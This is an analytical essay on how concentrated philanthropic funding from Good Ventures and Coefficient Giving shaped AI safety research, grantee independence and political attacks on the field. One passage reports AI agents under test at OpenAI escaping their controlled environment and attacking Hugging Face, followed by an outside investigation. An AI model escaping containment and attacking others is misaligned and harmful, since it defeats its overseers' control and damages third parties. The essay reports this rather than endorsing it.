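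Now suppose ten of the twenty donors use a second adviser, who also overlooks 30% of good projects but makes unrelated mistakes. The chance that at least one donor funds a good project rises to 86%, without any new donors. If both advisers overlooked the same projects, it would stay at 69%. The less the advisers' mistakes overlap, the more the second adviser helps. Coefficient helped pay Longview's early operating costs, and the two organisations work on the same risks, so their mistakes are probably related. But Coefficient has publicly welcomed Longview's independence, and Longview's digital minds fund shows that Longview does not simply follow Good Ventures' preferences.

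The donors' freedom to refuse also makes things harder for grantees. Habryka suspected in 2024 that most projects Open Philanthropy liked but Good Ventures would not fund failed to find another donor, though he said it would not surprise him if 60% succeeded. Muehlhauser replied that his team had consistently found funding for good right-of-centre projects. Grantees in this position have to appeal to several people with unusual tastes, and they may never learn who considered them. They can plan more easily around one large donor with predictable rules, although having twenty donors makes them safer if one leaves.

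Berger warned in his letter about 2025 that working with more donors would create "a natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" for the adviser to be cautious. AI safety once looked too strange for most donors, and Open Philanthropy could fund it because it had to persuade only one couple. An adviser with dozens of donors to satisfy may be slower to propose the next idea that sounds equally strange.

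## Did reliance on one funder narrow the research?

Researchers whose ideas seemed strange to Open Philanthropy had few other places to apply, and critics say this narrowed the field's research. A testable version of this claim is that research that competent judges rated highly went undone because one grantmaker declined to fund it.

A list of rejected proposals wouldn't prove that reliance on one funder narrowed the research. Some were presumably weak, and other applicants may have found money elsewhere or dropped the idea for a job at an AI company.

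### How one funder could narrow a field

The main funder can narrow research most directly by turning down good work. If it underrates a whole approach, everyone working on that approach fails to meet its funding bar, and they all need another funder at the same time.

Limited staff time can also narrow the research a funder supports, even without any bias against an approach. Suppose a grantmaker needs 20 hours to judge a proposal on a familiar subject and 50 hours for an unfamiliar one. In 1,000 hours they can judge 50 familiar proposals or 20 unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar proposals would have to be 2.5 times as valuable on average to be worth the time.

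Applicants can also narrow the field themselves by proposing what they think the funder likes, and grantmakers never see the ideas that applicants drop for this reason. Suppose a researcher can pursue only one of two ideas, and the main funder has a 30% chance of supporting one and a 10% chance of supporting the other. The disfavoured idea must then be worth more than three times as much to the researcher to be the better choice. If a second funder has an independent 30% chance of supporting either idea, the chance of getting at least one grant rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% for the favoured idea and 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37% for the disfavoured one. The disfavoured idea then needs to be worth only about 1.4 times as much.

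Early grants can shape a field for a long time because funded researchers train others. If two approaches start with ten researchers each, and one doubles every year while the other grows by 25%, they will have 80 and about 20 after three years. Even if both then grow at the same rate, the first will keep its four-fifths share. Open Philanthropy's technical team intended to influence the field this way.

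In the recruiting post *New roles on my team*, one of the team's stated aims was to "build thriving fields in high priority research areas". The team's parent organisation has funded MATS, a programme that now trains more than 100 aspiring researchers a year, according to Open Philanthropy.

### Where the 2024 money went

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) sorted the grants in Open Philanthropy's database by topic, mostly by their titles. It found $28 million of technical safety grants for 2024, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarks (tests of what AI systems can do). The remaining 32% went to all other approaches, including interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI system) and field-building.

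The donors' records are broadly consistent with this. Good Ventures lists ten AI grants from July to October 2024, seven of them for technical research. Four of the seven have "benchmark" in their titles, and these account for $3.8 million of the $5.2 million, or 73%. Good Ventures also made two larger grants that July for tests of how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks, *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* ($2.9 million) and *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* ($2.1 million).

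Spending over the whole year was more balanced. In his review of 2024, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research, including roughly $25 million for benchmarks.

| | Evaluations or benchmarks | Other technical work | Total | Share for evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count from the database | $19 million | $9 million | $28 million | 68% |
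| Berger's figures for the year | $25 million | $25 million | $50 million | 50% |
| Difference | $6 million | $16 million | $22 million | 27% |

The last row is only a rough guide to what the database count missed, because the two sources may define their categories differently. Some relevant grants are also filed under other headings. Around early 2025, for example, Open Philanthropy filed an $885,000 grant for AI safety research at the University of Texas under global catastrophic risks, so a search limited to the AI heading would miss it.

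The correction matters most for the trend. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* put technical grants, excluding those for evaluations, at $62.1 million in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023, and projected $10.8 million for 2024, a fall of 83% in two years. If the true figure for 2024 was about $25 million, the fall was about 60%. Open Philanthropy often makes large grants that cover several years, so some of the 2022 money may have paid for work in 2023 and 2024.

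Most of the evaluation grants came from a single request for proposals on benchmarks. One team's decision to issue it therefore moved about half of the largest funder's technical research money into one kind of work. That is a drawback of relying on one funder if the team chose badly, but it doesn't show that the team turned down better proposals to make room.

Coefficient Giving reports that one of the benchmarks, Cybench, which came out of its support for Percy Liang's group at Stanford, became a standard part of cybersecurity testing before companies release advanced models. *Brief analysis* objects that such tests may reveal when dangerous systems appear without stopping anyone from building them. This dispute is about what research can achieve, and it could also have arisen in a field with ten equal funders.

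### What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. It described 21 research areas, with stars on Open Philanthropy's favourites and daggers on those where applications would face a high bar.

| Group of research areas | Areas | Starred | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
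| Adversarial testing, in which one team tries to make another's AI system misbehave | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour, such as an AI faking agreement with its training | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Transparency of AI models | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Principled theories of how AI models behave | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The three high-bar areas were AI designs that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new ways of aligning superintelligence (getting AI that is far more capable than people to act as intended). Open Philanthropy made its preferences clear to applicants, advising anyone with a choice of topics to avoid these three and, ideally, pick a starred one.

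Open Philanthropy gave its reasons in a longer guide to the research areas. It thought that transparent designs and research into the nature of agency had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to" their tractability. For all three high-bar areas, it also said it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. In the call itself, it acknowledged a bias towards areas its evaluators knew.

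This is some of the clearest evidence that the largest funder's limits affected what researchers proposed. If its staff could not judge an area, they would hold good and bad work in it to the same high standard. A second funder would help only if it had people who could tell the good work from the bad.

The call was still broad in other ways. The guide said it was far from certain that existing research would be enough for superintelligence, and offered "planning grants" of three or six months to help people develop new approaches. Researchers could propose work outside the 21 areas, and the first application was only 300 words. Open Philanthropy also directed applicants to several other funders, including Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute.

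A call for proposals can reflect the judgement of very few people. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote the section on alignment risk for Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals, which offered up to $750,000 per project. They warned that the section might not represent the views of the organization as a whole, but applicants had little reason to ignore it, since it described the concerns of the people running the competition.

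### The admission of slowness

Berger wrote in early 2025 that Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety had been "too slow", and that it was now trying to catch up. It had struggled to hire senior staff, and a search for an outside expert to lead the work had failed. It had also been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants, and had taken too long to recognise that better AI models were making such research more productive.

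Security had suffered from a similar shortage. Berger said that Open Philanthropy had recognised early that preventing the theft of AI models was important, but that in recent years nobody there had been clearly responsible for it. Without anyone rejecting the topic, it received less attention than the funder itself thought it deserved.

Peter Favaloro, who took over the technical programme in late 2024, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held it back. But he wrote that when his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised at how few excellent, "shovel-ready" grants they found.

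His account makes it less likely that many finished proposals were waiting for money. It is weaker evidence about projects that nobody had developed. Few people will leave a job, recruit colleagues and write a detailed budget when the main funder has one person reading technical proposals. A search for projects that are ready to start will therefore miss most of those that people would have developed if funding had seemed more likely.

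The expansion since then supports the view that staff and procedures had been a constraint. Coefficient Giving now normally requires approval from only one person besides the grant's main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute. It has also started Project Tailwind to find people who could found ambitious new safety organisations. Staff time is still its main limit, and it expects to keep declining some good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

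Berger came close to admitting that valuable work went undone or started late. But he mainly regretted how much Open Philanthropy spent and when. The delay supports the charge of narrowness only if it held back some approaches more than others, as seems to have happened with security.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of idealised agents. One question in the field is how a rational agent should make decisions when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. Supporters think that without such a theory, people will not know whether methods that work on today's AI systems will keep working on much more capable ones.

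MIRI was the main organisation doing this research. In 2016, Open Philanthropy found the work hard to evaluate, so it arranged an extensive review of five results that MIRI considered among its best. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016), its technical advisers thought the agenda had limited potential to reduce risk compared with other research. They agreed that the agenda was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the method of training large neural networks, produced transformative AI within twenty years.

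Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $6.9 million in three grants. The first two came in 2016 and 2017. It recommended the third, $2.65 million over two years, in 2019 after an investigation by a separate committee. Open Philanthropy valued MIRI's early explanation of the alignment problem and its help in increasing the supply of researchers, so the grants don't show that it had come to believe in MIRI's agenda.

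The reviewers' prediction was about the future that now looks most likely, since deep learning has produced all the leading AI systems. This weakens the case that Open Philanthropy was careless to prefer other work, though it doesn't show that the theory was wrong. Other funders didn't rush to fund MIRI either. SFF's panel, which was generally friendlier to MIRI's community, recommended only $54,000 for MIRI in 2024.

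MIRI changed direction that year because its leaders had lost confidence in research as the main solution. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explained that they thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that MIRI would now put policy and public communication first. More money might still have kept more people working on agent foundations.

Mathematical research in general did better. Of the 25 grants that Open Philanthropy listed around early 2025, the largest technical research grant with a published amount was $1.56 million to Timaeus. Open Philanthropy described the group as using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how training data and a model's design determine its behaviour in new situations. The grants to Resolution and Tsimerman's institute also show that the funder would pay for theory when it trusted the people and could see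 a connection to real AI systems.

Agent foundations is weaker evidence than it first appears that reliance on one funder narrowed the research, because Open Philanthropy paid for some of this work even though its advisers did not rate it highly. The remaining disagreement is over who is competent to judge the research. Open Philanthropy chose its own reviewers, and by 2025 its staff admitted that they might not be able to recognise a good proposal about agency. Researchers who take the theory seriously might have rated the same papers much higher, but they would often have been judging their friends' work.

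### Campaigns to pause AI

Campaigning for a pause, as PauseAI does, is advocacy rather than research, but its funding is one test of whether the largest funder left out an approach that others took seriously. No such campaign appears among the 25 grants in Open Philanthropy's early-2025 list or the ten from 2024 on Good Ventures' list. The lists don't show whether these groups were refused or never applied.

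In a 2023 post called *We're Not Ready*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development, but that he was less sure a partial pause would help. He saw responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous, as a good compromise between people with different views. Supporters of a pause reply that companies under commercial pressure cannot be trusted to decide when to stop.

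Berger also worried about a political backlash, and in reviewing 2024 he wondered whether safety advocates had made "avoidable oversteps" that helped mobilise opponents of regulation. His examples were California's AI safety bill and disputes over openly released models, not PauseAI, but a funder with this concern would probably be cautious about a campaign whose central demand is more drastic than either.

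The campaigns survived without support from Open Philanthropy, the main funding adviser, though the lack of that support may have kept the movement smaller in its early years. Moskovitz, who provided most of Open Philanthropy's money, had not permanently ruled out supporting them. He and Tallinn are both funding PauseAI Global through SFF in 2026.

### Evidence from other sciences

Studies of science funding provide some evidence about the risks of concentration, though none examined a field quite like AI safety. *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2020) screened 3,567 articles and closely examined 92. Most of the arguments it found favoured spreading money among more researchers. A substantial share of the empirical studies also found that results stopped improving, or improved more slowly, as grants became larger.

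Those studies mostly concern how much each researcher or team receives, and don't directly compare fields with one funder to fields with many. One funder could make a thousand small grants, which is what the studies support, and twenty funders could all give to the same laboratory. The findings therefore give more reason to question Coefficient's recent shift to very large grants than its share of the field's funding. The studies also rely heavily on publications and citations, which may miss the benefits of expensive computing experiments or of a laboratory large enough to offer stable jobs.

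Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the influence of dominant scientists in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared publishing in their specialties with publishing in similar specialties whose eminent scientists had survived. After an eminent scientist died, their collaborators published less in the specialty. Other scientists published about 8% more, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

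The comparison is fairly good evidence that the star's presence had discouraged outsiders, because the timing of an early death has little to do with the state of a research field. Few of the stars controlled journals or grant panels when they died, so stars rejecting outsiders' papers and grant applications cannot explain most of the effect. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. They were also less likely to enter when the star's collaborators still influenced funding and publication.

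If AI safety works the same way, a respected grantmaker could narrow the field without turning anyone down, because people with different ideas would stay away. But a star scientist's death usually left the public research budget intact, whereas the loss of Good Ventures would remove most of AI safety's philanthropic money. A closer comparison would be a change in who chooses the grants while the budget stays the same. Favaloro's arrival in late 2024 doesn't isolate the effect of such a change, because the budget, the team and the abilities of AI models all grew soon afterwards.

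### Did the funder widen the field instead?

AI safety was a tiny field when Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began funding it, and much of the research that critics now call narrow might not exist without that support. The funder has backed projects based on quite different ideas about how to reduce risk, including Redwood's early work on AI control, Epoch's data on AI progress, research into security features for AI chips, and Theorem's work on ways to prove that AI-written code is correct.

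Open Philanthropy also helped fund projects that others had chosen, as when it added money to FLI's grant competition in 2015. Dario Amodei was the adviser who helped review the first-round applications, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant*. He later co-founded Anthropic, where many safety researchers now work.

That overlap suggests another explanation for narrowness. If funders, company researchers and academics in the field learned from the same people, they would tend to favour similar work even if the money came from many sources. Nick Beckstead, who led the large second funder that arrived in 2022, had helped write Open Philanthropy's request for alignment proposals the year before.

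Company hiring may also keep a promising approach small, by drawing away the people most able to pursue it. AI companies can give researchers access to their most advanced models and pay salaries that few charities can match. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its best grantees to budget for more computing power and higher pay so they can compete.

These explanations can reinforce each other. If companies have hired the best researchers on a subject, a grantmaker may see few good proposals on it and set a high bar for funding it. The next group of students then has less reason to study the subject.

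### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Each explanation makes somewhat different predictions about rejected proposals and about what happens when funding changes.

| Possible cause of narrowness | How independent judges would rate the rejected proposals | What would change the mix of research |
|---|---|---|
| The main funder's taste | Highly, especially in areas it disfavours | A new funder with different taste |
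| Too few grantmakers | Highly, across many areas | More staff at the existing funder |
| Beliefs shared across the field | Poorly if the judges are insiders, perhaps higher if they are outsiders | New people choosing the grants |
| Company hiring | There would be few strong proposals to rate | Salaries and computing that could compete |

Coefficient could start with its 2025 request for proposals. It could take a random sample of applications, remove the names and the original decisions, and ask researchers from inside and outside the field to rate them. Two years later, it could check which projects had gone ahead. Comparing starred areas with high-bar ones would show whether the labels made the field lose good work or only discouraged weak applications.

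A survey would also have to reach people who never applied, or who changed their topic after reading the list. The first application was only 300 words, so many people put off by the labels may still have a rough idea they could describe. Judges could rate these ideas alongside the ones Open Philanthropy received.

The short-lived FTX Future Fund offers an easier comparison. Researchers could sort its 76 AI grants by topic, separate those proposed by staff from those proposed by regrantors, and compare both groups with Open Philanthropy's grants from 2022. A similar mix of topics would point towards shared beliefs as the explanation. If the regrantors had supported many more of the areas that Open Philanthropy neglected, researchers could then check which projects in those areas stopped after the fund collapsed, and whether Open Philanthropy had turned them down.

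## Did reliance on one funder compromise independence?

A funder can support a wide range of research and still influence what its grantees are willing to say. Critics of the field's reliance on Good Ventures and its adviser, Coefficient Giving, have raised three worries. Grantees may keep quiet about the funder's mistakes. The funder may favour Anthropic, because Moskovitz invested in it and people close to Coefficient have friends and family there. And outsiders may dismiss sound work because of who paid for it. Each worry needs its own evidence, because a think tank that often criticises Coefficient could still have its reports ignored by senators over who funded them.

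### Do grantees keep quiet?

Apart from Moskovitz's admission that his 2024 exits had a chilling effect, most of the evidence comes from online arguments. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who were highly critical of it. He was less confident about the donors, and his best guess was that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could well affect whether a group got its grant.

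Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about basic premises, including whether AI posed catastrophic risks. He later shared a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticised AI companies. Two journalists on the list were not grantees, and he acknowledged the mistake. The other names are reasonable evidence that grantees felt free to criticise AI companies, but they don't show whether they felt free to criticise their funder.

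In a reply to Holly Elmore's EA Forum post *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, one commenter agreed that it was unhelpful to have one main funder and want to please it, but added that they had never taken Coefficient's money and did not adjust their opinions to suit it. Another thought people who cared about causes with little support outside effective altruism had to keep quiet or stop helping. A third blamed the job market, because people who hope for a large salary at Anthropic have a reason not to denounce the company. If the job market is the main reason people keep quiet, more philanthropic funders would do little to change that.

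The most outspoken critics also had less to lose than most. Habryka's organisation had already lost its Good Ventures funding, and Elmore's had never had any from Open Philanthropy. Their willingness to speak is therefore weak evidence of whether current grantees would.

Withheld criticism is hard to measure because outsiders see only what people publish. Ten public critics could be everyone with a complaint, or a tenth of them. Asking grantees directly may not help, since someone afraid to criticise a funder may also be afraid to admit it.

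Survey researchers sometimes use a list experiment to estimate how many people have done something they may not want to admit. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have held back criticism of a funder". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them, not which ones. If the first group averages 2.1 true statements and the second 2.4, about 30% of people have held back criticism.

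AI safety is a small field. With 200 respondents and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points. An estimate of 30% would be consistent with anything from almost nobody holding back to more than half doing so.

### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. According to Forbes India, he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and it was worth an estimated $500 million that November. Tuna said they did this to put any "significant financial return" back into philanthropy and to remove any appearance of a conflict of interest. Neither the couple nor their foundation owns part of OpenAI.

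Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made the shares far more valuable, but outsiders can't look up the size of the stake. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the prospectus disclosed only Amazon and Alphabet as significant shareholders and did not name investors who held less than 5% and were not selling. UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* puts the listing valuation at $1.5 trillion, so an investor who wasn't selling could have held almost $75 billion of shares without being named.

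Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). If Forbes based its estimate on that valuation, the stake was roughly 0.27% of the company. The table shows what the same percentage would be worth at other times.

| Anthropic's valuation | Value of a 0.27% stake |
|---|---|
| $5 billion, in a 2023 funding round | $14 million |
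| $183 billion, in 2025 | $500 million |
| $965 billion, in 2026 before the listing | $2.6 billion |
| $1.5 trillion, at the listing | $4.1 billion |

Anthropic has issued many new shares, which reduces each existing investor's percentage ownership. Moskovitz's percentage was therefore probably higher in 2023 and lower by the time of the listing, so the table understates the first value and overstates the last two. The 2026 values would also be too high if Forbes used a valuation above $183 billion or if the vehicle has since sold shares.

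Even so, the stake has probably grown from a small part of the couple's wealth to a substantial one. At $500 million, it was about 2% of the roughly $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and the foundation combined. At $4.1 billion, it would be about 20% of that sum.

Because the shares are now in a nonprofit vehicle, Moskovitz can no longer get richer from them, but the money available for his philanthropy still rises and falls with Anthropic's value. If a campaign for stricter regulation reduced the company's value by 1%, the vehicle would lose about $41 million at the listing price, many times what such a campaign usually costs. An Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their own shares to charity acknowledged that depending on the company's success for future donations was still a source of bias.

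Other large donors have similar financial interests. Anthropic's investors include Tallinn and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, according to Asianet Newsable. A group could replace all its Coefficient money with grants from these donors or the OpenAI Foundation and still depend on funders with shares in a leading AI company.

### Family and career ties

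The personal connections between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic predate Anthropic. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, was once Dario Amodei's roommate and is now married to Dario's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. Dario Amodei was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when he and Karnofsky shared a house, according to the EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*.

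Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff in 2024 to join a foreign policy think tank, though he stayed on the board at the time. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he said he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end any confusion about his role in funding decisions, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. A commenter suggested that he was among the people who stood to lose the most money from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky replied that his wife was not planning to sell all her shares, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights.

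He later joined Anthropic and led the development of its revised responsible scaling policy, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, an interview, recounts that Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, also moved to Anthropic. Elmore publicly responded to Carlsmith's move with "Sellout".

These ties could bias even a grantmaker with no financial interest in Anthropic. People tend to trust their friends' judgement, and staff who might one day want a job at a company have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Moving Moskovitz's shares did not reduce either influence. The same connections may also have helped Open Philanthropy better understand how AI companies work.

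### The accusation about PauseAI US

Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, wrote that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause, and that she now knew it had done so "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She also accused its staff of lying to her. In the post, she did not say what the reasons were or how she had learned of the motive she alleged. One commenter pointed out that a refusal could mean anything from strong opposition to a judgment that the group fell just short of the funding bar.

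The funder's staff have denied the general charge. Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that most guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy turned people down were wrong. He thought AI companies were creating enormous risks, and said that groups Open Philanthropy had directed money to regularly proposed policies that nearly all the leading companies opposed. When Smith asked Berger in 2026 about the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said it was "definitely not". He also didn't think Coefficient had the personal stakes that others had in the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. That may be true of its staff, but its main donors' charitable vehicle holds Anthropic shares.

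Moskovitz is unlikely to have had a simple financial motive in 2023. He still owned the shares personally, but at that year's $5 billion valuation they were probably worth tens of millions of dollars at most, a tiny part of his fortune. In 2026, with the stake worth far more, he gave to PauseAI Global through SFF, which also counts against a financial motive.

Honest disagreement could explain the refusal, since Karnofsky had publicly preferred responsible scaling policies to a partial pause. But he and his colleagues may have formed their views partly through years of conversation with the people who founded Anthropic. If so, Open Philanthropy could have sincerely rejected PauseAI's strategy while being closer to Anthropic's point of view than a funder without those friendships. Elmore's account and the staff's denials would then conflict less than either side suggests.

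PauseAI US survived without Open Philanthropy's funding. Elmore expected to need $440,000 a year for a staff of three, and she named FLI and SFF among the group's funders. FLI has since recommended a $200,000 grant, according to Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026). Elmore thought the group's finances were probably healthier and more varied than those of most effective altruist charities. However, FLI and SFF both have close ties to Tallinn.

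### Who should pay an outside evaluator?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to The Next Web. The two groups then published a 91-page report.

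Coefficient pays for much of Redwood's work. It gave Redwood $36,566,000 in November 2025 for work on AI control and research into what happens when a model only pretends to accept its training, and made a larger grant in 2026. Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and he didn't think companies should be left to regulate themselves.

Philanthropic money lets Redwood investigate OpenAI without depending on OpenAI for its salaries. But Coefficient's main donors have an indirect interest in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. A report that embarrassed OpenAI could help Anthropic and so increase the money the donors' vehicle can give away. This doesn't mean Coefficient influenced the investigation. A similar investigation of Anthropic would be a harder test of Redwood's independence, because embarrassing findings could reduce that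 money.

METR publishes stricter limits on its donors than most groups do. The table shows how several organisations handled money from the AI industry in early 2026, according to Transformer.

| Organisation | Policy |
|---|---|
| METR | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large AI companies |
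| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses money from leading AI companies and, for now, from their employees |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI | No published conflict-of-interest policy on gifts from the companies' employees |

METR added that in practice it was usually much stricter than its rule, and that it had turned down donations to stay, and appear, impartial. But the rule does not mention donors who merely own shares in an AI company, so taken literally it would allow METR to accept money from Moskovitz, Tallinn or Schmidt. Anthropic similarly requires the outside bodies that review its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. A reviewer could meet that condition even if its largest donor owned billions of dollars of Anthropic stock.

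An evaluator also needs access to the company's systems and records, and METR cannot get this by refusing donations. OpenAI chose both investigators and let them into its offices. An evaluator that expects to need the company's permission again has some reason to be tactful, whoever pays its staff. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher, told Transformer he thought individual evaluators would struggle to resist competitive pressure without accountability rules for the whole industry.

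### How opponents use the funding ties

Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Sumability's summary of the story, *Silicon Valley Billionaires Fund AI Fellows in Government to Influence Policy*, ethics experts were concerned that the fellows helped draft legislation. Critics also noted the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Supporters replied that the fellows provided technical knowledge that the government lacked.

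The story also connected Open Philanthropy to RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two think tanks whose experts advocated licences for AI developers. Licensing can protect established companies from smaller rivals, so someone who already suspected Open Philanthropy of helping Anthropic could read a safety proposal as a business strategy, even if the experts had reached their conclusions independently.

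Later attacks came mainly from the American right. In September 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted an unnamed former defence official who accused RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, of deliberately getting government roles for people who shared his fears about AI. A RAND spokesperson replied that Matheny valued a wide range of views and that RAND did not approach AI through the "lens" of an existential threat.

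The attacks intensified in 2026. The Dossier, a newsletter opposed to AI regulation, accused staff of the Center for AI Safety of founding a fake grassroots group, Humans First, to win over conservatives. It cited more than $12 million that Coefficient had given the centre. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared the story in a post with over 21 million views. He has also called groups linked to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

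Government officials joined in that September. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) described official Defense Department accounts posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". It also cited a report by the news site Axios that a White House memo had attacked the movement as catastrophist, globalist and sectarian. These attacks came after OpenAI's security breach and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who had warned that AI might soon kill everyone.

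Conservative activists responded to Coxon's warning by investigating who funded the nonprofits that shared his concerns. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican recalled that one activist traced the funding and drew attention to METR. Because METR refused money from AI companies, critics could not easily accuse it of working for them, but they could still accuse it of belonging to a network campaigning to slow the companies down.

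*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, described the METR and Redwood report as part of a coordinated effort. Much of its evidence was forum accounts, former jobs, political donations and shared funders. Such ties can be a reason to check the investigators' work more carefully, but they don't show that anything in the report was false.

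The Review treated grants from Tallinn and Moskovitz as evidence of the same network. A second donor can keep a group open if the first one leaves, but it won't make the group look more independent to someone who sees both donors as members of one movement. A grant from an unconnected foundation or a conservative donor would do more for the group's apparent independence than a larger one from Tallinn.

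It is hard to tell how much these attacks have reduced the groups' influence. Trump has called the risk from AI a hoax, so he would probably reject a safety group's conclusions whoever funded it. The reactions of undecided legislators and officials matter most, and counts of hostile articles or social media views don't measure them. The philosopher Peter Singer defended effective altruism in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* by pointing to the lives that donations to GiveWell's recommended charities are expected to save. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that effective altruists don't care about people, but it gives an undecided senator no reason to trust a report on AI.

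### Donors who fit the politics

Coefficient Giving acknowledged in its 2025 appeal to donors that some policy groups are better off with funding from others, because a group's funding sources affect its "positioning and influence". For example, a right-of-centre group benefits from donors known to be right-of-centre, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors.

The trouble over Humans First illustrates the problem. Its founders wanted conservatives to take AI risk seriously, but their employer had received millions from a donor whom The Dossier called a "leftist billionaire". A conservative donor might have made the group more credible, though critics could still have objected to the founders' jobs.

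If a conservative donor funds a group on Coefficient's recommendation, critics who later found out could accuse the donor and the group of concealment. The arrangement is easier to defend if the group discloses Coefficient's role from the start and the donor has rejected some of its recommendations. But disclosure may defeat part of the purpose, since people who distrust Coefficient would know it was involved.

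### Journalism that Coefficient pays for

Coefficient is the main donor to Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of AI and the organisations Coefficient funds. Tarbell, the charity that publishes Transformer, also supports journalists at other outlets. The Dossier dismissed NBC's coverage of Humans First by pointing out that Tarbell paid the reporter's salary.

Transformer discloses its funding in articles where it is relevant, such as *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, which reported that Coefficient employees were among the donors to congressional candidates who support AI regulation. These disclosures can still be incomplete. Its article on Anthropic employees' giving originally disclosed money from Coefficient, but the editors later had to add a disclosure about Longview, another Tarbell donor.

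The same article is also some evidence of independence. Transformer printed Elmore's accusation against its own main donor and warned that Coefficient's influence could persist if Anthropic's employees let it decide where to give. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised political groups on the pro-regulation side. But readers can't see which stories the editors decided not to pursue, so these examples don't rule out subtler caution.

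### Which safeguards would help?

Disclosing funders takes little effort and lets readers decide how sceptical to be. It works better when readers can check the conclusion. Outsiders cannot see most of the records behind an investigation into a private company, so they must rely on the investigators' honesty. Knowing who funds the investigators gives outsiders a reason to doubt the findings but does not help them check whether the findings are correct.

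Many of Coefficient's top grantees want caps on the share of funding that comes from any one source. A cap helps more against self-censorship, because a group that can survive losing a funder has less to fear from criticising it. It does little to protect the group's reputation, because critics can cite a large grant whatever share of the budget it covers.

Refusing company money can conflict with a cap on one funder's share of the budget. Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $10 million, with $3 million from Coefficient, $3 million from other philanthropists and $4 million from AI companies. If it gives up the company money and Coefficient replaces it, the evaluator no longer depends on the companies, but Coefficient's share rises from 30% to 70%. If other donors replace the money instead, Coefficient's share stays at 30%. If nobody does, the budget falls to $6 million and Coefficient's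 share rises to 50%.

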